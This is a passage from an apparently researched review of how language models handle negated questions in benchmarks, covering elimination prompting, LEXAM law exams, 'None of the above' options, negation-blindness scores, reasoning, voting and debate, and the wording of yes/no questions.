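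Elimination can work better when the prompt doesn't ask the model for a wrong answer. In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) used FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, to score each option as an answer to the plain question. They removed every option with a below-average score, then asked the model to choose from the rest. This method beat an ordinary multiple-choice prompt on five of eight tasks and came close on the other three. In a follow-up test, the method raised scores by 7 to 19 points on four logic tasks but lowered them by 2 to 6 points on four tasks about common sense or social situations.

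The method avoids the problem of negated questions because a program, not the model, rejects the option with the low score. For the same reason, it can't show whether a model understands negation. Balepur and colleagues point out that with two options, the choice and the elimination can never contradict each other. If one option has a 70% probability and the other 30%, the program always chooses the first and eliminates the second.

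The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the gains from scoring suggest that eliminating wrong options is not itself the obstacle. A small model's scores for the plain question were enough to rule out many wrong options, even in tasks where the model often failed to pick the right one directly.

### Negative questions in law exams

Researchers created the negative questions above by changing the task, but real exams also contain negative questions. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, in English and German, and was updated in 2026 with newer models. Some of its multiple-choice questions ask for the correct statements in a list, and others ask "Which of the following statements are incorrect?"

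Each question lists two to five statements, and each answer option is a combination of them, such as "i and iii". Each question has one right option and, in the basic version of the test, three wrong ones. Guessing therefore scores 25% on both plain and negated questions, which avoids the problem of unequal baselines. Both kinds of question also require the same work, because a model has to judge every statement and then report either those it finds correct or those it finds incorrect.

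All the models did significantly worse on the negated questions. Models that reason before answering had the largest drop, which Fan and colleagues call counterintuitive, and small models fell to roughly the level of guessing. There are several reasons to be cautious about taking these results as evidence that the problem persisted into 2025 and that reasoning did not solve it.

Professors wrote the questions for different exams, and the negated ones are not rewritten versions of the plain ones, so they may cover harder material. Scores can differ widely by subject and language alone. On a set of 385 questions with four options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% in English and 65% in German, and 75% on interdisciplinary law but only 55% on public law. If negated questions were more common in the harder courses, even a model that handled negation perfectly would score lower on them.

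The prompt may also have made the negated questions harder. It told models that only one choice "is correct" and asked them to explain why each "incorrect answer" was wrong. In a negated question, the correct choice is a list of incorrect statements. A model therefore has to distinguish whether a choice is correct from whether its statements are correct, much as the models in the biomolecule example had to track two negations. A prompt that asked for the "matching option" would remove this complication.

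Reasoning models may lose more points partly because their scores are higher to begin with. GPT-5 scored 63% on the four-option questions overall, while several small models scored between 24% and 30%. A model already close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, has little to lose. If strong and weak models missed the negation equally often, the strong ones would still lose more points. The reversal formula implies the same for questions with two options.

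### Why a missed negation can look like guessing

The small models' scores are hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues chose the wrong answer options at random. Suppose a question lists four statements, of which i and iii are incorrect, and asks for the incorrect ones. A model that knows the law but misses the negation will look for "ii and iv", which may not be among the options.

With *m* statements, there are 2^*m* combinations, including "none of the statements". One is right, and three of the remaining 2^*m* − 1 appear as wrong options. The chance that the options include the answer that would be right without the negation is therefore 3/(2^*m* − 1). The last column below assumes that the model classifies every statement correctly as true or false, always misses the negation, and guesses among the four options when that answer is missing.

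| Statements in the question | Possible combinations | Chance that the reversed answer is offered | Score on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Three | 8 | 43% | 14% |
| Four | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| Five | 32 | 10% | 23% |

A model that misses the negation scores zero on questions with two statements, which is easy to recognize, but 23% on questions with five, which is almost the same as guessing. A score near 25% on the longer questions could therefore come from a model that knows no law or from one that knows all of it but ignores the word "incorrect". A strong model might also notice that its answer isn't among the options, reread the question and correct itself, in which case the score wouldn't show the initial error.

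When the options include all 32 combinations of five statements, the reversed answer is always among them. Fan and colleagues tested seven models this way, and accuracy fell sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69% with four options to 36% with 32. That is still far above the 3% expected from guessing, and about what a model would score if it judged each statement correctly 81% of the time. They did not report separate results for plain and negated questions, though this version would show missed negations most clearly.

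A paired test would be easy to build from these exams. The answer key records which statements are correct, so each question could appear once asking for the correct statements and once asking for the incorrect ones. The law, the language and the difficulty would be identical, so any remaining drop in accuracy would come from the wording. With every combination of statements among the answer options, a tester could also count how often a model gave exactly the reversed answer.

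People may lose marks on negative questions too, and the study by Fan and colleagues does not show whether the models' drop is larger than a law student's would be. A bachelor-level law student scored 60% on 30 of the four-option questions on Swiss law, and a doctoral-level jurist scored 80%. Fan and colleagues did not give separate human scores for positive and negative questions, and 30 questions would be too few to measure a modest difference.

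The 2026 update added a version with 16 options, on which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 52%, compared with 6% for random guessing. The researchers report the effect of polarity only for groups of models, so these scores don't show whether the newest models still struggle with negated questions.

### Questions with no correct option

A model that can identify wrong answers should detect when every option is wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on general exam questions from MMLU and medical questions from MedMCQA. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which removed most lucky guesses, and then changed those questions in several ways.

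In one version, the model judged each option separately and answered "Yes" or "No". In another, "None of the above" replaced the right answer. The table shows results for the MMLU questions without worked examples. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and each had answered every question in its own set correctly in the original format.

| Model | Accepts the right option | Rejects a wrong option | Chooses "None of the above" when it is right |
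|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97% | 42% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91% | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 60% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that models may choose the option that seems least incorrect without treating the others as wrong. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by ranking the right answer first, but judging one option on its own also requires a cutoff between right and wrong. GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options, even though it had chosen the right answer over every one of them when it could compare them. If each question has three wrong options and the errors are independent, it would accept at least one wrong option on about 61% of questions.

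Answer bias could produce similar verdicts. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of right options and 58% of wrong ones, as expected of a model that can tell them apart but leans heavily toward "Yes". The test did not include the negated form, "Is this answer incorrect?", which would help distinguish a bias toward the word "Yes" from a belief that several options are right.

The researchers also found that when four open models mistakenly answered "Yes" to a wrong option, their confidence was 84% to 99% of what it was when they correctly answered "Yes" to the right one. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers counted only wrong options that the model had already accepted, and for each question they used the one it was most confident about.

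A tendency to answer "Yes" doesn't explain the low scores on "None of the above" questions, which suggest that most of the models tend to choose a wrong answer rather than reject the whole list. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 60% to 69%, but "None of the above" was the answer in every example, so part of the gain may have come from copying the pattern.

Another possible explanation for the drop is that models recognize the right option from their training data and know too little to answer once it is removed. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a paper from the Spanish university UNED, reports that accuracy fell by 10% to 93% when models could not rely on recall. Several large, widely used models fell below chance. Accuracy fell more on public questions than on private ones, which suggests that models had seen some of the public questions during training. Shallow knowledge, rather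 than difficulty in rejecting options, may therefore explain part of the drop.

More recent models may handle such options better, though the evidence is indirect. In the law exams, Fan and colleagues found only a modest drop in accuracy when "None of the statements" was a choice. That choice was not necessarily correct, so those questions did not always require a model to reject all the others.

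A model may also follow an instruction to choose an option by picking one it can recognize as wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arithmetic, specialist and medical questions with no valid answer. Models with further training after the text-prediction stage often chose an invalid option anyway, while models without it did better. In the two-option tests, by contrast, small untuned models did especially badly. Following instructions helps a model when the task is to name a wrong option, but can lead it to pick an answer when it should refuse to choose.

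Telling models that they may refuse can help show whether they choose a wrong option out of obedience or because they didn't notice the problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer with meaningless text and told the models that they could reply "no answer" if no option was correct. GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33%. On the rest, they still picked an option, although the prompt no longer required it.

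## Models that give the same answer to a question and its negation

A model that picks the same option as both right and wrong contradicts itself, but it may have been guessing both times. Kim and colleagues' negation-blindness score excludes most such guesses by counting a repeated answer only if the model got the plain question right.

The table shows five invented pairs of answers about capital cities.

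| Country | "What is the capital?" | "What is not the capital?" | Negation-blind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Madrid (right) | Madrid (wrong) | Yes |
| Canada | Ottawa (right) | Ottawa (wrong) | Yes |
| France | Paris (right) | Lyon (right) | No |
| Australia | Sydney (wrong) | Sydney (right) | No |
| Turkey | Istanbul (wrong) | Ankara (wrong) | No |

Two of the five rows count, so the score is 40%. The model also gave the same answer to both questions about Australia, but that answer was not the capital, so it was correct for the negated question. The model answered both questions about Turkey incorrectly, but its answers were consistent with each other, because if Istanbul were the capital, Ankara would be a correct answer to the negated question.

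The score's denominator is all five questions, including the two whose plain form the model got wrong. The model repeated its answer for two of the three capitals it knew, or 67%. A model that knew no capitals would get a perfect score of zero, so a fair comparison between models needs both figures.

### Four forms of one question

The questions come from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with web pages that contain the answers. The model receives the text of a page with each question, so it can take the answer from the text instead of from its training. The published percentages are consistent with 356 questions per task. Two small OpenAI models helped rewrite the questions, and three people checked the results.

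| Task | Plain form | Negated form |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar? | Did {not Jimi Hendrix} set fire to his guitar? |
| Multiple choice | Who set fire to his guitar? (four names) | Who did not set fire to his guitar? (same names) |
| Fill-in | ____ set fire to his guitar. | ____ did not set fire to his guitar. |
| Free answer | Who set fire to his guitar? | Who did not set fire to his guitar? |

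The prompt for the yes/no task explains that "{not X}" means someone or something other than X, and a model counts as blind if it says "Yes" to both the plain question and its negation. In the other tasks, it counts as blind if it answers "Hendrix" to both. For multiple choice, a program chose three names from the passage as the wrong options, preferring names of the same kind as the right answer. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply meant the same as the right answer to the plain question.

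### How often the models repeated themselves

The last column gives blindness as a share of the questions whose plain form the model got right.

| Task | Model | Plain form right | Negated form right | Blindness, all questions | Blindness, known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | GPT-3.5 | 76% | 57% | 31% | 41% |
| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 85% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| | Mistral 7B | 91% | 66% | 32% | 35% |
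| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 47% | 50% | 55% |
| Multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 63% | 36% | 38% |
| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 95% | 31% | 68% | 71% |
| | Mistral 7B | 96% | 33% | 67% | 70% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 65% | 34% | 35% |
| Fill-in | GPT-3.5 | 86% | 49% | 49% | 57% |
| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 87% | 49% | 49% | 57% |
| | Mistral 7B | 84% | 56% | 43% | 51% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 46% | 53% | 60% |
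| Free answer | GPT-3.5 | 89% | 55% | 43% | 48% |
| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 88% | 65% | 34% | 39% |
| | Mistral 7B | 86% | 72% | 28% | 32% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% | 70% | 26% | 31% |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer ones. Yoon and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52% of its correct answers when they negated the question, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40%.

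The most striking results came from multiple-choice questions, where LLaMA 3.1 8B got 95.22% of the plain questions right but only 31.18% of the negated ones. Its blindness score was 67.70%. Guessing would have scored about 75% on the negated questions. Of the 245 negated questions LLaMA got wrong, it had answered 241 correctly in their plain form.

Blindness scores from different tasks are not directly comparable because chance produces different scores on them. A model that knew every plain answer but replied at random to the negated form would score 50% on yes/no questions, 25% on multiple choice and close to zero on the two open tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 50% on yes/no questions therefore matches chance, while its 26% on free answers is far more repetition than chance would produce.

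Kim and colleagues conclude that low accuracy on negated questions doesn't necessarily mean more blindness. Their first example is GPT-3.5, which had the lowest blindness on yes/no questions even though Mistral was more accurate. But GPT-3.5 knew fewer of the answers, so it had fewer chances to count as blind. Among the answers each model knew, GPT-3.5 was blind on 41% and Mistral on 35%. Their second example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was less blind than Mistral on free answers despite being less accurate on both forms. Claude is still less blind when only known answers are counted, but the two scores differ by only six questions.

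The four models ranked in the same order on free answers in a smaller test on another question set, Natural Questions, with blindness from 36% to 46%. The team then replaced "not" with words and phrases picked at random from a list that included "never", "by no means" and "hardly". Three of the scores moved by about one point, and LLaMA's rose by five. But some of these substitutes don't reverse a question. For example, "Who hardly smokes the hookah in Alice in Wonderland?" has no clear answer.

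### Odd questions and reasonable misreadings

Hardly anyone would seriously ask "Who did not set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival?", because almost everyone alive in 1967 is a correct answer. A helpful reader might assume the "not" was a mistake and answer the question the writer probably meant. A model that did the same would have detected the negation and disregarded it, which is a different fault from missing it and arguably not a fault.

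Some of the negated questions are more natural. "Which team did not win the first 'Super Bowl'?" makes sense because only two teams played. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still answered both forms with the winners, the Green Bay Packers, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to the Kansas City Chiefs for the negated form. One question is weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues don't report separate scores for natural and unnatural questions, which would show how much of the failure to register negation comes from odd wording.

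Other items are faulty. "How many avenues do not radiate from the Arc de Triomphe?" has no sensible answer, and "Who did not Simple Simon meet on his way to the fair?" is ungrammatical. One draft list of wrong options for the first Roman emperor included a Latin form of Augustus's name. The team printed that list to show a different error, in which the software had labelled a town as a person, and says that people later corrected all the lists.

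Yoon and colleagues screened their questions and removed 17% as ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning. Bad grammar is therefore unlikely to explain the repeated answers they found. But they told the screening model not to reject a question for being unusual in ordinary conversation, so the models they tested could also have taken a "not" for a mistake.

Answer bias can distort the yes/no scores in either direction. Since every plain item has the answer "Yes", a model that always said "No" would earn a perfect score. The wording can also make "Yes" the right answer to both forms. In one example the team gave to the model that wrote these items, the question is whether Kiefer Sutherland was born before Christian Slater, and the negated form puts "no" in front of Sutherland's name. If that means "someone other than Kiefer Sutherland", the answer is still yes, because billions of other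 people were born before Slater, but the test would count a model that gave this answer as negation-blind.

### Size, examples and fame

Blindness to negation decreased on all four tasks as LLaMA 3.1 grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. In multiple choice, it fell by 37.08 points, to about 31%. The small version already answered 95% of the questions without negation correctly, so better knowledge can't explain much of this improvement, and the larger model must have acted on the negation more often.

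Gains in other families were smaller. On free answers, Qwen2.5's blindness fell from 47% at 3 billion parameters to 38% at 72 billion, and LLaMA 3.2's fell from 43% at 3 billion to 41% at 11 billion. The published blindness of 46% for the 1-billion version of LLaMA 3.2 must be a mistake, because every blind answer is wrong and the model got only 34% of the negated questions wrong.

Examples in the prompt had mixed effects. The team gave LLaMA 3.1 eight solved questions and varied how many were negated. With only plain examples, blindness was 10.51 points higher on yes/no questions and 8.52 points higher on multiple choice than with only negated ones. On the fill-in task, blindness was lower after plain examples (56%) than after negated ones (61%), but that difference is small enough to be chance. However, an older model, text-davinci-001, also did worse after seeing solved negated questions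 in the Stanford tests of 2023, so negated examples don't reliably help.

Kim and colleagues found more blindness when the answer was famous, measuring fame by the number of views of the answer's Wikipedia page. Blindness changed little across the less famous half of the answers and then rose. For LLaMA 3.1, the gap between the least and most famous quarters reached 31.25 points. Models probably also know more of the famous answers, which by itself raises the blindness score. But LLaMA got at least 85% of the plain questions right on every task, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

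The team attributes this to a shortcut that models form from a familiar question to its familiar answer, and says the shortcut is strongest for popular facts. Models used it even though the passage in the prompt contained the answer. If the team is right, the reversal formula from the scaling studies predicts scores that are too high.

### Reasoning before the answer

Using only prompts, the team tried three ways to get the models to reason: asking for a chain of thought, asking them to break the question into parts, and asking them to criticize and revise their first answer. The table gives average blindness over the four tasks.

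| Model | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | Breaking into parts | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 35% | 41% | 38% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 47% | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 36% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41% | 29% | 35% | 35% |

There is little evidence for Kim and colleagues' warning that such prompts can make blindness worse. Blindness rose in only 8 of the 48 combinations of model, method and task, always by less than five points, and five of those eight involved GPT-3.5. The largest improvements were much bigger. For example, a chain of thought cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's blindness on the fill-in task from 53% to 26%.

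The written reasoning shows how a model can restate a negation and still fail to apply it. In one fill-in item, GPT-3.5 had to name a Swedish actress who didn't win an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. It first stated that Ingrid Bergman had won the award. It then wrote that, according to the question, this actress had not won, and concluded that the answer was Ingrid Bergman. The model treated the negated sentence as a mistaken description of Bergman instead of a reason to name someone else.

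Training a model to reason at length worked better than asking it to. The team tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 worked reasoning examples, which took about 35 minutes on eight processors. Its blindness on free answers fell from 46.91% to 17.42%, and its accuracy on the negated questions rose from 50% to 81%. Accuracy on the plain questions fell by only three points, so the drop in blindness doesn't come from lost knowledge.

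The tuned model often addressed the negation late in its reasoning. When asked which player was not sent off in the 2000 Charity Shield, an English football match, it first worked out that Roy Keane had been sent off. Then it wrote, "But wait, the question is asking which player was NOT sent off", and named a player from the opposing team. The untuned version incorrectly answered "Roy Keane".

Kim and colleagues use these chains to answer the objection that models take "not" for a typing error. They argue that reasoning models clearly recognize the negation, so ordinary models' blindness to it isn't merely the result of treating the word as an error. This reply is weak because the chains come from the tuned model and don't show how the untuned one interpreted the question. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured a shift in preferences in untuned versions of several models,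 including LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but the shift doesn't show whether a model dismisses the "not" as a typing error.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, had a blindness of 35.11% on free answers. That is better than GPT-3.5's 42.98%, about the same as LLaMA 3.1 8B's, and worse than that of Mistral 7B or Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that longer reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. The team compares o1 only with GPT-3.5. o1 may have missed the negation, or it may have noticed the "not" and decided it was a mistake. Its answers alone don't show which.

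Newer models do much better on clear yes/no questions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic problems and asked each one in five forms. For example, after stating that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet, they asked "Is the ground wet?" in one form and "Is the ground not wet?" in another. Five models, two of them tested at two levels of reasoning, got both forms right on 92.3% to 99.1% of the problems. Part of the improvement may come from easier questions, since these are in ordinary English and state most of the facts needed to answer them.

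More reasoning helped unevenly here too. GPT-5.4-mini without extra reasoning got all five forms right on 60.3% of the problems. Asking for a chain of thought raised this only to 61.7%, while turning up its built-in reasoning raised it to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% whichever method Gu and Chen used.

The total stayed the same even though more reasoning had two large, opposite effects. GPT-5.4 went from 50% to 94% on problems with stacked negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" But on problems about what holds for all or some members of a group, it began to reply "Cannot be determined" to questions that had definite answers. On pairs with a single negation, its score dropped from 98.6% to 92.3%, and 26 of the 27 failures involved one of these replies. In a paired test that recorded only right and wrong answers, this caution would have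 looked like trouble with "not".

### Voting and debate

Combining several models is another possible remedy. Kim and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the voting version, the program took the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed. In the debate version, each model saw all three answers without the models' names and argued for or against them, then a moderator model gave a verdict. The table shows blindness, with one single-model method for comparison.

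| Method | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three models alone | 40% | 46% | 51% | 34% |
| Majority vote | 38% | 42% | 55% | 51% |
| Debate | 6% | 30% | 36% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with chain of thought | 48% | 19% | 26% | 23% |

Voting did slightly better than the average model when the answers came from a list and worse when they did not. Vote-splitting probably explains much of the difference. If three models are asked to name a city that is not the capital of Spain and two say Madrid, Madrid wins. If only one says Madrid and the others say Seville and Bilbao, the two correct answers are counted separately, and Madrid still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

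Suppose three models each miss the negation in 40% of questions, independently of one another. On yes/no questions, all the models that notice the negation give the same answer, and a majority vote misses it 35% of the time. On open questions where no two correct answers match, the figure rises to about 50%. Voting works unusually badly on open negated questions because they have one tempting wrong answer and many right ones.

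On ordinary questions the ranking is reversed. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested groups of five copies of one model on seven general benchmarks. A single Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a majority vote 76.9%. They also proved that discussion doesn't change the average belief in the right answer under a simple model of debate, in which each participant gives an answer more weight for every peer who chose it. If participants start 60% confident in the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers they hear will support it, so their average confidence stays at 60%.

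Real debaters can also give reasons, and a single remark can expose a missed "not". This may be why debate helped more with negation, though the comparison doesn't establish it. The debate prompts also made the models write more before answering, and the team didn't test a model working alone that wrote as much.

Debate's best result, 6% on yes/no questions, is also its least reliable. A moderator that leaned toward "No" would have lowered the blindness score while getting more of the plain questions wrong, and Kim and colleagues published only blindness scores for debate, voting and the prompting methods, not accuracy on the plain questions. On the other three tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku alone, using a chain of thought, had lower blindness than the debate among three models.

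## "Incorrect" and "not correct" in yes/no questions

Hasan and colleagues built a benchmark in July 2026 to tell missed negations apart from answer bias. They included questions about conclusions that follow and conclusions that don't, and worded the same negated question in different ways, such as "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?". In four of the strongest models, accuracy differed by more than 50 points between the two wordings.

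### Four cells and three measures

A program generated the benchmark's 14,320 prompts from fifteen templates. Each prompt states a premise, usually with a word such as "probably", "might" or "must", and asks about a conclusion. Eleven templates are valid inferences. For example, if Savir must be at the party, then he is probably there. The other four are invalid inferences, such as concluding that Savir will probably come because he might.

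Each inference appears in plain and negated questions, which gives four cells with these correct answers:

| Inference | Plain, "Is it true that…?" | Negated, "Is it false that…?" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | No |
| Invalid | No | Yes |

The team tested 29 models with chain of thought turned off where possible. OpenAI's GPT-oss models always reason, so the team set them to their lowest reasoning level. They scored only the first word of each reply and counted anything other than "Yes" or "No" as wrong, so the results reflect quick answers rather than the best the models can do.

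The team used three measures. Answer bias compares accuracy where "Yes" is correct with accuracy where "No" is correct. Polarity sensitivity is the drop in accuracy from plain to negated questions. The competence floor is the lower of the "Yes" and "No" accuracies. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of zero, and one that flips a coin has a floor of 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.4% on valid plain questions, 63.6% on valid negated ones, 64.8% on invalid plain ones and 49.1% on invalid negated ones. Its three measures follow from those four numbers:

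| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer bias | (99.4 + 49.1)/2 − (63.6 + 64.8)/2 | 10 points toward "Yes" |
| Polarity sensitivity | (99.4 + 64.8)/2 − (63.6 + 49.1)/2 | 26 points |
| Competence floor | Lower of 74.3 and 64.2 | 64.2% |

### What negation cost each model

The half with valid inferences is easier to interpret. When the question was negated, Sonnet 4.6 lost 36 points on these inferences, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 13, falling from 89.2% to 76.2%.

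| Model | Valid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, plain | Invalid, negated | Answer bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 76% | 98% | 37% | −20 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 64% | 65% | 49% | +10 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 25% | −25 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 71% | 89% | 24% | −34 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95% | 9% | 35% | 94% | +73 | 22% |

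GPT-5.4-mini leans toward "No", which is the correct answer to negated questions about valid inferences, so its slightly better score on those questions than on plain ones doesn't show that it handles negation well. DeepSeek-R1 32B leans toward "Yes" and accepted 65% of the invalid inferences even in plain questions, so its 9% isn't good evidence of a severe failure to understand negation.

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. When Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor using only the plain questions, the number rose only to 10, so negation did not cause most of the low floors.

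Among the stronger models, much of the drop in accuracy came from one wording, "Does it not follow that…?" It is one of the five negated forms included in the figures above. On average, the 29 models answered 29% of questions worded this way correctly, compared with 49% to 58% for the other four forms. Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on it than on the others. Because this form makes up a fifth of the questions, a 60-point shortfall on it lowers a model's average by 12 points, nearly as much as Opus's total loss on valid inferences.

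These three models scored 50% or 51% on "Does it follow…?" and "Does it not follow…?" questions combined, as they would if they ignored the "not" completely.

### One negation in two wordings

To test whether the wording itself was responsible, the team added "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?" and compared them with "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", keeping the inferences and expected answers the same. The 29 models averaged 52.3% accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid", and 25 of them did better with the prefixed words.

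The table shows six models. The plain scores are approximate because they come from published averages over the plain and negated forms.

| Model | "Correct" or "valid" | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | The same replies, scored as answers to the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 91% | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
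| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77% | 66.6% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 74% | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

A fixed preference for one answer word can't explain these gaps, because it would affect both wordings equally. Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" to 23.5% of the questions with a prefix and 84.5% of those with "not", although the correct answers were the same.

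The last column gives the scores if "Is it not correct that…?" means the same as "Is it correct that…?", as it can in a rhetorical question. Every "Yes" to a valid inference then counts as right instead of wrong. Five of the six models come within about nine points of their plain scores.

Sonnet was still judging the inferences, mostly answering as if the "not" were absent, rather than simply saying "Yes" more often. It scored 82.5% under the plain scoring. If it had said "Yes" to a random 84.5% of the questions, it would have scored only 66%, because 11 of the 15 templates are valid. Gemma 4 31B seems to have been less consistent, since its accuracy was not good under either scoring.

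### What "Yes" means after a negative question

A model's "Yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" could mean "Yes, he might" or "Yes, that is not correct". The first is a sensible answer and the second is an error, but a test that records only the first word would score them the same.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how often this matters. They asked eight models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. In one condition, the models had to answer with a sentence that began with "yes" or "no". The researchers then classified each reply in two ways. They applied a fixed rule that took "yes" to affirm the word named in the question, and they had Claude Sonnet 5 interpret the whole sentence.

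The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, averaged over models and languages. On a sample of the conflicts after negative questions, three other judge configurations each agreed with the sentence more than 92% of the time. The moral judgments in the sentences also nearly matched those in free-form replies, so the models' judgments had mostly stayed the same while their use of "yes" had changed.

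In English, the meaning of "yes" depended on where the negation stood:

| Question | How often "yes" affirmed the named word |
|---|---|
| "Don't you think what he did was wrong?" | 99% |
| "Wasn't it incorrect of him?" | 97% |
| "Do you not agree with what he did?" | 22% |

Each row also includes similar questions, such as those with "right" in place of "wrong". After "Do you not agree…?", "yes" usually meant "I do not agree", though figures for individual models ranged from 1% to 50%.

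This makes it hard to decide how to score "Is it not correct that…?" Its "not" comes after the subject, as in "Do you not agree…?", where "yes" usually confirms the negative. If models follow that convention here, Hasan and colleagues scored them fairly. But English speakers also use "Is it not correct that…?" as a formal version of "Isn't it correct that…?", where "yes" confirms the positive. The models' replies fit the second reading better, but models that missed the "not" would give the same replies.

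Another of the benchmark's results suggests that the rhetorical reading isn't a complete explanation. "Is it not probable that…?" can sound just as much like an invitation to agree, yet the models averaged 56.5% on it, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that…?". Perhaps they process "not probable" as a unit and so keep the negation, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Sycophancy is a less likely cause. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. On average, the models agreed 7 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?". For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was 42 points. If recent Claude models tended to say "Yes" whenever the user seemed to want agreement, they should have done so here too. However, choosing a cat's name is very different from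 solving a logic problem, and the same models agreed more often when the user ended with "maybe?".

Testers could resolve much of the uncertainty by asking for a full sentence, such as "Savir might be there" or "It is not the case that Savir might be there", and scoring that instead of the first word.

### Conclusions that may still be true

The negated questions about invalid inferences have a different problem, which also affects the prefix wordings. Suppose the premise is "Savir might be at the party" and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The benchmark expects "Yes", but the premise doesn't make the conclusion false, because "might" is true whether Savir's chance of coming is 10% or 90%.

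A careful reader could therefore answer "No" to both "Is it true that he will probably come?" and "Is it false that he will probably come?", meaning that the premise establishes neither. The benchmark marks the second answer wrong. The question "Is it invalid to conclude that he will probably come?" avoids this difficulty, because a conclusion that doesn't follow is invalid whether or not it is true.

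Gemma 4 31B's results fit this distinction well. It answered almost every question with "valid to conclude" or "invalid to conclude" correctly, so it could clearly identify the invalid inferences. Yet it scored only 37% on them across all five negated forms, which means it averaged about 22% on the four forms other than "invalid to conclude". Some of its errors came from "Does it not follow…?", where the expected answer is not in dispute, but many of the others may have been defensible.

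The disputed cell also distorts the measure of answer bias. Opus 4.7 is biased 25 points toward "No" across all four cells, but 2 points toward "Yes" on plain questions alone. The apparent preference for "No" comes from the negated questions, where it answered "No" about three-quarters of the time whether or not the inference was valid. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, still leans 22 points toward "No" on plain questions.

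Hasan and colleagues checked whether disputed logic could explain the low floors. They removed two valid templates that some logicians might reject, and the number of models above 50% stayed at nine. They kept the invalid templates because nobody seriously disputes that those inferences fail. That is true, but removing valid templates doesn't address the objection here, which is to the expected answer when the question says "false".

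Other tests have the same weakness. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open-weight models questions such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" about texts on law, medicine and finance. The models averaged between 52% and 61% on yes/no questions, where guessing scores 50%. None answered every version correctly for any text, but that standard is strict. Each text had more than 54 versions, so a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would pass on only about 6% of texts.

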